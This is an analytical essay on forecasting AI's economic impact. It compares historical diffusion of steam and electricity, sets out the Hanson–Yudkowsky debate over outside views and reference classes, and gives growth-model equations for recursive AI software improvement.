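Steam had an even slower effect on growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, measured it by growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output among its sources, such as more workers, more machines and better technology. He found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, which puts the peak at around 1870. Even then, steam added less to yearly growth than information technology has in recent times. From 1830 to 1860, productivity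 across the British economy, counting capital as well as labour, grew by only about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year.

Some of this delay had little to do with slow adoption. Crafts found that steam reached its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850, so for much of the century after Watt, steam's impact in Britain was held back by the lack of a better engine as well as of factories and railways to use it. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the speed of invention hardly matters to their forecast. If AI methods improve much faster than steam engines did, that part of the delay should be much shorter.

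An optimist could also argue that the delay will be shorter still for AI, since it fell from about a hundred years for steam to about forty for electricity. Crafts (2002) describes steam's effect as long delayed compared with that of later technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that diffusion is still speeding up. Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, reaching 40 per cent of American adults within two years compared with 20 per cent within three, but computers were expensive and the figures don't measure how many hours people spent using each.

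### The causal claim in the comparison

The comparison with electricity is useful only if the same causes that delayed the gains from electricity will delay the gains from AI. Many other similarities, such as the need for large power stations, prove nothing about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that output rises only after people have made complementary investments, reorganised their work and satisfied themselves that the new technology is safe. A complementary investment is something else a buyer has to pay for before the technology is much use, such as a new factory building designed around electric motors.

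This claim is a simple causal model. Suppose a technology takes 5 years to invent and 5 years to turn into products, and firms then take 30 years to reorganise around it, so its full effect arrives after 40 years. If AI researchers could reduce the first stage to nothing, the full effect would still take 35 years. In practice the stages overlap, but faster invention would still shorten the total only a little as long as reorganisation is by far the longest stage.

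Much of the model does not depend on historical cases. Firms clearly have to change how they work before a new tool helps them much, and much of what their staff know is not written down. The evidence on safety comes from AI itself, in hospitals, courts and self-driving cars. Electrification gives little support for the safety part of the claim, because electric motors made factories safer. With group drive, factories no longer needed holes in floors and walls for the belts, through which fire could spread, and many owners paid lower insurance premiums as a result.

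Forecasters need the history mainly to estimate how long reorganisation will take, because knowing that firms must reorganise is not enough to tell whether they will need three years or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as it did with past general-purpose technologies. That estimate carries over to AI only if the pace of reorganisation depends on the same things as before, and some of these clearly differ. Manufacturers often needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, while a law firm can try a language model in its existing building. But factory owners also had to find good layouts by experiment, one industry after another, and firms that use AI may have to find new ways of working in much the same way.

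### If AI does the adapting

The most serious objection is that AI might do the reorganising itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and his co-authors replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and this process to eventually produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do no longer apply.

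AI could remove several of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. Engineers took decades to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI as capable as a good engineer or manager could help with the redesign itself, by studying a firm, proposing a new way of working and helping to carry it out. Motors also had to be built, wired up and installed, whereas a developer can copy software to millions of computers at once. And a firm may need hardly any reorganisation to use an AI that can do a person's whole job, because the AI could fill an existing role. Firms that still refused to change might lose their customers to new ones that had used AI from the start. Something similar happened in the 1890s, when some companies built new factories around electric power while others were still running steam-era plants.

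Narayanan and Kapoor already answered part of this in the original essay. A company can release a product to everyone in a day, but people still have to learn what it is good for and where it goes wrong. They also think AI will take over AI research gradually, since developers already rely heavily on AI, and they see no reason to expect a single moment when self-improvement begins. Better software also doesn't make clinical trials run faster or lead regulators to waive them.

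These replies are convincing for medicine, but less so for work done entirely on computers, where an AI can test a new way of working many times at little expense, much as AlphaZero played against itself. The claim that people need time to learn a tool also assumes that people will go on using AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor assume they will, and expect human jobs to consist increasingly of instructing and supervising AI, because firms will find poorly controlled AI too unreliable to be profitable.

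They accept, however, that a firm whose staff approve every action by an AI will lose to less careful competitors. They expect firms to rely instead on audits, automatic monitoring and systems that ask for help when uncertain. People can then supervise far more work than they could approve step by step, so human speed limits diffusion less. How much less depends on how reliable AI becomes, and that depends largely on invention, the stage that matters least in their forecast.

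In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on a different argument. The social effects of a powerful technology come from complicated interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. Their examples are AI companions and the "AI psychosis" that some people have linked to chatbots that flatter their users. Most observers had expected neither, but many had predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has not happened.

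This is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers an economic upheaval directly from the abilities of a new model. But it applies to slow forecasts as well. If people can't predict how society will respond to AI, they can't be sure it will respond as slowly as it did to electricity.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and that diffusion is slow where safety matters, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. A gradual start doesn't show that the later stages will be gradual. By 1919, American factories had been electrifying for thirty years without much benefit, and an observer could have concluded that electricity would never raise productivity growth, just before it did. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that even in the decade that followed, productivity grew by 5.6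 per cent a year in manufacturing alone, far below the 30 per cent growth across the whole economy that Davidson calls explosive.

### Other technologies give other dates

A forecaster could also choose technologies other than electricity. The table below takes the delay between an early milestone and a later one for four technologies and adds each delay to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

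| Technology | From | To | Delay | Same delay from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Greatest effect on British growth, about 1870 | about 100 years | 2120s |
| Electricity | Edison's first central stations, 1881–82 | Start of the productivity jump, about 1920 | almost 40 years | about 2060 |
| Smartphone | First iPhone, 2007 | Most American adults own a smartphone | under 10 years | by 2032 |
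| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | First use in war, 1945 | under 7 years | 2029 |

The forecast also depends on the starting year. If the forecaster counts instead from 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, the date based on electricity moves to about 2050.

The dates differ so much partly because the later milestones are different kinds of event. People bought smartphones quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this adoption, and would ask how much it changed the way people work. The comparison with smartphones is therefore reasonable for forecasting how many people will have access to AI, but poor for forecasting economic growth. Even for access it has a weakness, since many people can now use AI on a phone they already own.

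Nuclear weapons came quickly because one government paid for the project and was its only customer, so nobody had to wait for millions of firms to reorganise. The same physics also led to nuclear power, which developed very differently. Accidents at a power station mainly threaten the people who live nearby, and many countries saw a strong public backlash. Narayanan and Kapoor say this backlash is widely thought to have severely limited the industry. They consider nuclear power the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, and nuclear weapons a fair one only for military AI. They leave military AI out of their forecast, so it does not cover the uses for which nuclear weapons, the fastest of these precedents, are most relevant.

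A local takeoff would resemble the bomb project more than the electrification of factories, because it needs only one organisation to use AI effectively. An AI company that uses its own systems for research doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a law firm to change how it works. It would still face some of the limits on invention, such as the supply of computer chips and the time experiments take. But the forty years American manufacturers took to benefit from electricity are a poor guide to how long such a company would need.

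## Yudkowsky's objections to surface analogy, and the replies

Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, and their forecasts are very different. Yudkowsky thinks such comparisons are weak evidence unless the same causes are at work in both cases. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he asked why the jumps in growth Hanson cites had happened, why they resembled each other, and whether their causes still operate. He thought that if nobody could answer, nobody should be surprised when the pattern fails. House prices, for example, rose for a long time and then fell without any great change in what drives them.

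The post was part of a long debate on the two men's shared blog. On the same day, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects and would probably arrive within a century; deep insights could be more powerful than crude analogies or fitted trends; and long-run trends were only weak evidence about the future. They disagreed most over whether a single AI, written directly by programmers, would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. He thought they differed because he trusted concepts from growth economics, while Yudkowsky trusted concepts he had worked out himself.

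### Sharing one property does not guarantee another

Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that two things can share one property and differ in every other, so one similarity alone is no reason to expect another. He used this against AI researchers who expected a network of artificial neurons to become intelligent because brains have neurons too. A computer chip and an abacus can both add, but the chip's designers don't rely on that resemblance. They can prove that the chip will add from how each transistor behaves, and the proof would hold even if nobody had ever made an abacus. If the chip gives 2 + 2 = 5, they can also trace the mistake, whereas a failed argument from resemblance has no faulty step to find.

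*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, illustrates the objection with an argument from Plato. Plato reasons that sleeping and waking are opposites, and each leads to the other. Life and death are also opposites, and life leads to death, so he concludes that death must lead back to life and that souls survive in Hades. Yudkowsky has Plato defend this as an outside view. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, points out that dying works differently from falling asleep, Plato accuses him of pleading a special case, like a software manager who insists that this project won't be late.

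Hanson replied that a few bad analogies are little reason to distrust the rest, because noticing similarities is so useful. Things often resemble each other because similar causes produced them. Yudkowsky himself described how someone could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either from having seen it kill other people or from knowing that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, stops nerves from working muscles. The prediction from past deaths succeeds because Socrates's body works like everyone else's, even if the person making it knows no chemistry. The chemistry matters when something changes. If someone removes the coniine from the cup, a person who relies only on past deaths will still predict death and will be wrong.

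A defender of analogy could also appeal to simplicity. Suppose one thing has a hundred properties, and a forecaster knows only that another thing has the first of them. Assuming that the second thing has all hundred is simpler than assuming some particular mixture. But the other ninety-nine can be present or absent in about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations, so a complete match can be the most likely single combination and still be very unlikely. The analogy is stronger if the forecaster finds more shared properties, or a reason why the properties occur together.

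Hanson's other reply was that a similarity may look superficial to Yudkowsky but structural to someone who knows the relevant theory. He had noticed that each jump in growth gave its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last, and had suggested causes, such as better ways to copy a neighbour's methods. This is a good defence of his forecast that the gains from AI will spread, because a critic can check whether those causes still operate. It is a weaker defence of his forecast of doubling times, which relies on the earlier jumps having been similar in size and gives no mechanism that would make the next one match them.

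Yudkowsky answered that people must decide which events belong together before comparing them, and that this decision may settle the argument in advance. Hanson, for example, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and AI, and anyone who accepts that label has nearly accepted that AI will resemble the other three.

Hanson had also said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is very awkward to carry. People notice this by imagining how they would fit the pin into the kit. Yudkowsky thinks forecasters also choose their reference classes by imagining how things work, so even an outside view begins with an inside view. Hanson replied that the concepts he relied on were more than an arbitrary list of past events.

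### How similar the past cases have to be

Psychologists have shown that the outside view gives more accurate forecasts than people's own plans for tasks like Christmas shopping and student essays. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks Hanson applied the result too widely. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he uses illustrative figures for the students to compare the evidence behind a forecast of a student's essay with that behind Hanson's forecast.

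| | Student's essay | Next growth mode |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | More than 150 assignments | Four eras, from animal brains to industry |
| Similarity | The same kind of task each time | Evolution, hunting, farming and factories |
| Evidence that details mislead the forecaster | 121 cases in which picturing the details made students more optimistic | None from forecasts of growth |

The students' record supports the conclusions that the student will probably finish one day before the deadline and that a forecaster should ignore the student's reasons for expecting this time to be different. Hanson drew similar conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky found Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of a week or two interesting but unconvincing, because the cases differ too much. He objected more strongly to Hanson's warning that people would make excuses for treating AI as an exception. The evidence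 that such reasons mislead people came from students and shoppers, and it may not apply to someone thinking about how an AI would improve itself.

Hanson thought this was unfair because he had answered Yudkowsky's arguments at length rather than using a single projection to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually do that, but said that in the 2008 post Hanson had treated further argument as a sign of pride. Hanson has also said he never meant that outside views always win, only that people neglect them.

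Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this in 2005, in a mailing-list thread Hanson started about inside and outside forecasts. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that the cases don't influence each other and all come from the same process, like repeated rolls of one die. He thought nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to provide an outside view of when it would arrive.

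Hanson replied that psychologists had never required anything so strict. He suggested using a reference class of all predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented. Even a unique event fits this class, because someone has predicted it. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had a ready-made list of such predictions, so a sceptic would remember the failures and a believer the successes. For him, an outside view meant looking up "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". His objection is a good one against a list drawn from memory, but researchers could partly avoid the problem by setting inclusion rules before looking at the outcomes.

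Phaecrinon concedes in the dialogue that similarity is a matter of degree. Someone who has seen many people sleep can be fairly confident that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat. Plato answers that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. If a forecaster has seen only people sleep, eight hours is a reasonable first guess for the cat. Hanson also sees no definite point at which comparisons become useless. This is a good reason to keep his growth data as evidence, but to trust them much less than the students' records.

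Yudkowsky thought that any one of four features of AI would prevent forecasters from deriving its growth rate from the human economy's. AI could improve every part of itself, think at the speed of transistors, manufacture things molecule by molecule, and create other minds with goals it had chosen. Hanson answered that economies have always improved themselves in many ways, including how they make improvements, and that manufacturing has slowly become more precise. Hanson is right that self-improvement is not new, but people have never been able to speed up their own neurons, and a large enough difference of degree would still put AI outside the range of past cases.

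Forecasters can sometimes predict something new by breaking it into familiar parts. Phaecrinon's example is the first Moon landing. Engineers had no earlier landing to learn from, but they had tested the parts and could calculate how they would work together. Plato replies that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have often worked, so relying on them is still an outside view. Software teams similarly divide a new project into pieces and estimate each from past work. A forecaster could do this for some parts of AI research, such as building chips, but has no comparable record for an AI that redesigns itself.

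### Reference class tennis

If forecasters can use loosely similar cases, each can choose a different reference class and call it the obvious one. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He discusses four rival classes for AI in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

| Reference class | Who chose it | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
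| Farming and industry | Hanson | The whole economy moves to a faster rate of growth |
| The origin of life and of human minds | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | A break so large that earlier trends are no guide |
| Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power | The inventor Ray Kurzweil | Improvement continues along the same curve |
| Failed prophecies of a new world | taw, a contributor to the discussion site Less Wrong | Nothing transformative happens |

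Yudkowsky's own reference class contains two events. When life began, natural selection started to produce complicated designs, where before there had been only chance. When humans appeared, they could design things much faster than natural selection could. He thinks an AI that designs better AI would be a change of similar size, but he doesn't use these events to calculate how fast that change would be.

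The contributor taw classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none had ever come true. Many people would accept that belonging to this class is a reason for caution. But someone could have put a correct forecast of the Industrial Revolution in the same class, so a zero success rate can also depend on which predictions a person counts.

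Yudkowsky says that after the event, somebody will always be able to claim to have picked the right reference class. They can compare AI to farming if it speeds up the whole economy, to the origin of life if one project leaves everyone else behind, or to the failed prophecies if nothing happens. These comparisons don't help anyone choose a class beforehand. Phaecrinon makes the same complaint about Plato, asking why death should resemble sleep and not a candle that burns out and stays out.

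Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about whether contact with aliens would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to look at past cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extend a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improved, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people often choose a conclusion and then look for a reference class that supports it.

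Peter de Blanc, a reader of *The Outside View's Domain*, explained the problem with Bayes' theorem:

p(H | D, I) ∝ p(H | I) × p(D | H, I)

H is the forecast, I is background information, and D is everything else the forecaster knows about the case. The last term is the probability of seeing D if the forecast is right. An outside view uses only p(H | I) and leaves out D. Two people who know the same facts can therefore disagree just because they treat different facts as background.

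Suppose taw starts with a 1 per cent chance that AI will transform the world, and another forecaster starts with 10 per cent. Both then learn something about AI that is twenty times as likely if AI will transform the world as if it won't. Their estimates should rise to about 17 and 69 per cent. They still disagree, but both would have made a serious mistake by ignoring the evidence. But if the evidence is only a plausible story, it may be about equally likely under either outcome, and the estimates should barely move. Hanson worries that people overrate this kind of evidence in detailed forecasts.

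Yudkowsky also thinks it is a mistake to look for one historical curve that AI must follow. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. The number of transistors per chip grew exponentially. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step in the human lineage. These facts are consistent because they concern different processes. Counting how often each kind of curve occurs would be useful only if AI's curve came from the same distribution. He wants a causal model that explains why each past process had its curve and then predicts one for AI.

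In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson replies to Yudkowsky's accusation that he believes in "one true analogy". He denies that any natural law makes all big jumps in growth alike. He treats the arrival of humans, farming and industry as a weak prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can change. He thinks the three events suggest that such jumps are very rare, that their gains have become more widely shared, and that better ways to share innovations were their main cause.

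Hanson accepts that AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But he says that dozens of factors have appeared, disappeared or changed in importance over the last few million years, and growth suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. If there were sixty such factors, the starting estimate of the next one's chance of causing another such speedup would be 1 in 20. Hanson would raise that estimate if economists' knowledge of growth showed that this kind of factor was unusually powerful.

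Hanson would review many models of growth and many attempts to apply them, noting what had raised or lowered growth and in what conditions. He would then ask which of these cases AI most resembles and which parts of the AI scenario matter most. He trusts categories tested in this way more than Yudkowsky's newer ones, such as a "basic" change in how a system improves. Until AI starts to improve itself substantially, he thinks, people should mostly use the old categories to understand AI, not the other way round.

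This answer is better than just naming another class because it gives a reason to prefer growth transitions to a loose collection of prophecies. Growth transitions belong to a subject with tested theories. But the number of past factors depends on how finely someone divides them, so Hanson's starting estimate still involves a choice. His categories also come from economies in which humans did the research, and economists could not test whether the categories would still work once machines did it.

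Causal models don't remove disagreement either, and Yudkowsky admits that people often find different models "obvious". He still prefers disputes about models because each side can point to a supposed cause, ask how simple and regular it is, and look for evidence of it. When two people have different reference classes and each expects the other to accept theirs, he says he doesn't know what they should do next. Hanson's proposal to study the causes of growth gives them a next step and brings Hanson's position closer to Yudkowsky's.

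### When the researchers change

Yudkowsky's fourth objection comes from economics. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised forecasts based on the Phillips curve, which describes how unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. A government might see this pattern and accept permanently higher inflation in return for more jobs.

Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is 2 per cent, and 4 per cent when inflation is 5 per cent. The government lets inflation rise to 5 per cent. At first wages lag behind prices, so firms find it cheaper to hire. Then workers come to expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for pay rises to match. Firms lose the advantage, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent while inflation stays at 5. The old pattern was real, but it depended on what people expected, and the new policy changed their expectations. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation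 and high unemployment at once.

Lucas argued that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires modeling things the policy will not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. When he first met Kurzweil, he asked about a graph on which the price of computing power kept falling at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had the causes backwards, because human engineers produced the trend and it should speed up if much faster engineers took over their work.

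A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose the researchers run on those computers, so that each doubling also makes them twice as fast.

| Doubling | Speed of researchers | Months needed | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |
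| 10th | 512× | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 |

The total never passes 36 months, because 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 18 × 2 = 36. In theory, the researchers complete infinitely many doublings within that time, and computers become infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky also gives a version in which the researchers speed up continuously. Let *s* be the time they experience and *t* the time on the calendar. If their speed is e^s, then ds/dt = e^s, so their speed at time *t* is 1/(c − t), where *c* is a constant. This becomes infinite when *t* reaches *c*. With a doubling for every 18 months the researchers experience, that happens after about 26 months, instead of the 36 it takes when the speed rises in steps.

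Yudkowsky doesn't believe either date. Computers can't become infinitely fast, and progress might not even roughly follow this curve before it reached physical limits. However fast researchers think, they are also limited by how quickly their equipment can build and measure things. He concludes only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. Moore's law would keep its old pace only if chips became harder to improve at just the rate that researchers became faster, which he would regard as an unsupported coincidence.

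Yudkowsky expects critics to object that no one has ever measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip. Unlike transistor counts, difficulty and knowledge are quantities he introduced himself. He replies with the extreme case of a mind running a million times as fast as a human one. It could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and live through the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. He asks whether anyone would still expect such a mind to take 18 months to design its next computer.

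Another objection is that machines have long helped to produce Moore's law. Engineers use computers to design and check chips, and they need more of this help with each generation because the problems get harder. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in successive chips, although computing power grew faster than the investment. The steady trend therefore came from growing effort, which the 36-month calculation leaves out. If AI researchers became faster but the rest of the effort stopped growing, they would need more time than the table shows.

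Physical work also limits the gain. Suppose 12 of the 18 months in each doubling go into thinking and 6 into making and testing the new chips. Even infinitely fast thinking would then cut the doubling time only to 6 months, a threefold speed-up. Yudkowsky would still be right that progress would outpace the old trend, but it would fall far short of an intelligence explosion unless AI also shortened the physical work or made do with existing chips. He expects AI to make do with existing chips by improving its own programs.

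Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor experiment is a historical example of a causal model predicting better than a trend. The physicist's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite with a neutron-absorbing rod inside. Each time they pulled the rod out a little further, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that the number would keep climbing, though the earlier pulls alone suggested another plateau. He was right, and the number doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

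Fermi knew that the chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. Below one, the reaction levels off, and above one it grows. Yudkowsky tells the story to explain what he would like to know about AI, and he admits that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium. The story shows why knowing a mechanism can be useful, but it doesn't show that a rough guess about one is better than a well-measured trend.

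The Lucas critique is also more damaging to Kurzweil than to Hanson. Kurzweil extended a single trend past the point where its causes would change. Hanson expects the current growth rate to end, and the earlier growth modes he identifies had different causes. The critique applies more narrowly to his assumption that the next jump will be about as large as earlier ones. Humans had much the same brains in the farming and industrial eras, so the jump between those eras shows little about what would happen if brains improved.

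Hanson often pictured the future as an economy of copied human minds. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important changes, because AI developers could also make minds faster, larger or better designed. He thought adding more minds mattered less than making them larger or faster, and that improving their design mattered most. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual work. He argued that ignoring these changes would make Hanson's growth rates too low. Hanson answered that leaving factors out of a model didn't mean he thought they were negligible, since every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that everything Hanson's model left out would make growth faster.

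### Loose predictions in place of exact ones

Yudkowsky also thinks forecasts from analogy are more exact than anyone's knowledge allows. He doubts that Hanson can know the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year. He realises this is close to arguing "I don't know, so you can't know either", which he calls suspect.

Hanson was less certain than the range of doubling times suggests. In a comment on *The Weak Inside View*, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. He described such a failure as one or two bits of surprise, which is about as surprising as a coin landing heads once, or twice in a row. The range is much easier to defend with this warning attached.

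Yudkowsky would match the method to the problem:

- If a forecaster understands every part precisely, a detailed calculation can predict something new. Engineers plotted the path of the first Moon rocket before anyone launched it.
- If people have done very similar tasks many times but tend to be too optimistic, the forecaster should use the statistics of past cases.
- If the causes themselves have changed and nobody understands them precisely, the forecaster should draw only loose conclusions about them, and only where nearly all the reasons point the same way. Yudkowsky calls this the "weak inside view".

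Yudkowsky puts AI in the last group. He says progress should speed up if engineers think a million times as fast, but he won't say by how much or whether growth will be exponential. He thinks progress might even quickly reach the limits of physics and stop. He strongly expects a superintelligence to make progress at least as fast as humans do. But he doubts that even a complete understanding of intelligence would let him calculate how long an AI would take to solve unsolved problems, because the answer might depend on which solutions exist.

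Yudkowsky was reluctant to give numbers partly because he had come to distrust an earlier estimate of his own. He had used Moore's law to predict when computers would match the brain, but then decided that the figure meant little unless programmers copied the brain's methods, since a better program might need far less computing power and a worse one far more. When Hanson later suggested comparing Yudkowsky's theory with past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

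Yudkowsky's prediction is looser than Hanson's and therefore harder to test. Hanson's forecast will clearly have failed if machines do most human work and the economy still doubles only every ten years. Yudkowsky predicted that "eventually" some AI would improve itself rapidly within one project. He gave no date, so no number of years without such an event can refute him. If many competing firms shared the gains from advanced AI and none pulled far ahead, that would count strongly against his prediction, but the evidence might come too late to help anyone prepare.

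In *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon argues that causal forecasts are at least easier to test than claims about which things are most alike. Two people can check whether faster computers speed up research, but they can't run an experiment to decide whether AI is "really" more like farming or the origin of life. He has a point, though Hanson's reference class also produces a testable number once someone has chosen it. Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with Plato's warning that two people who argue about causes may come to agree on something foolish, while either of their conflicting outside views would have been more reliable.

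A record of past forecasts could show whether surface analogy or causal reasoning is more reliable. Yudkowsky wondered how well loose causal reasoning had done when the underlying causes changed and it conflicted with a surface trend, but he could hardly think of a case. Hanson has said he is sceptical of this "weak inside view" and would like to see systematic data on which styles of reasoning proved right. By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's original request. He proposed that each side write down how much improvement it expects from more computing power, faster thinking or better programs, and say which assumptions it thinks history has already ruled out. He also conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but denied that this made a reference class the best alternative.

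Kokotajlo had studied the research on forecasting and advised people to use the outside view far more than came naturally, but he later came to share some of Yudkowsky's doubts. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he complained that the label gives weak arguments undeserved credibility. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2005 about people who presented analogies of their own choosing as if they were statistics. Kokotajlo proposed more exact terms, including "analogy", "trend extrapolation", "deference" to experts and "bias correction".

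He also criticised averaging an outside-view forecast with an inside-view forecast using weights chosen by intuition. Suppose the outside view gives 2080 for transformative AI and the inside view gives 2040. Equal weights give 2060, but a forecaster who gives the inside view 80 per cent of the weight gets 2048. Without a record of past predictions to set the weights, the forecaster's intuition determines much of the answer. One reader of the essay agreed that people often give outside views too much weight, but thought it better to say so directly. Giving up the term seemed to that reader like a linguistic solution to a disagreement about method.

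## The case for causal models of AI progress and growth

Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to model what drives progress in AI, but he was reluctant to put numbers into such a model himself. Economists and AI forecasters have since built quantitative models. Each modeler has to make assumptions about how much research AI will do, how much harder each advance will be than the last, and what will run short. Others can then change one assumption and see how far the forecast moves. The forecasts range from an intelligence explosion within a few years to an effect on growth too small for most people to notice, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

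### An equation for research

Many of these models contain an equation for how research improves a technology. For AI software it is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software quality, meaning how much useful work the software does on a given set of computers. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. The constant c only sets the overall pace.

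Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the factor is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 19 per cent less time than the last. If β is 1.3 instead, the factor is 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

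| Doubling of software quality | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| 5th | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| First ten together | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every column. With β at 0.7, the total time never passes 64 months, however many doublings follow, but with β at 1.3, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research. So AI that improves AI does not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's calculation about Moore's law, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, is the same equation with β set to 0, which assumes that computers never become harder to improve.

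### Estimating the parameters

If λ is 1, two equally good research teams make progress twice as fast as one. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41 per cent, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast when the software is twice as good.

Nobody can observe either number directly, but forecasters can estimate the ratio between them from the period when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the increasing difficulty. In that case:

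λ/β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if software quality doubled every 12 months while research effort doubled every 15 months, the ratio would be 15/12, or 1.25, so 1 per cent more research effort would eventually make the software 1.25 per cent better. Once AI does the research, that improvement provides 1.25 per cent more effort, which leads to a further improvement of about 1.6 per cent, and so on without limit. With a ratio of 0.8, the successive improvements would shrink, and an initial 1 per cent of extra effort would lead to a total of 5 per cent extra effort. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the ratio is above 1.

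Forethought, a group that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, compares these two growth rates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the ratio is above 1, and the first AI systems able to take over AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, without more computing power.

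Research in the economy as a whole looks much less promising. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Their figures imply a ratio of about 0.32 for the country's overall productivity. The case for an explosion in software alone therefore depends on software being easier to improve than most of what researchers work on.

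The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35, the ratio is the same as when λ is 1 and β is 0.7, but each doubling takes only 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the limit rises from a little over five years to about ten. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs to know λ itself, which depends on how well researchers can divide up their work.

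The effect of adding researchers may also change as their number grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models use the same λ for any number of researchers, so going from a thousand to two thousand speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from a billion to two billion. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, considers this implausible because researchers can split a problem into only so many useful parts. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, probably with some delay.

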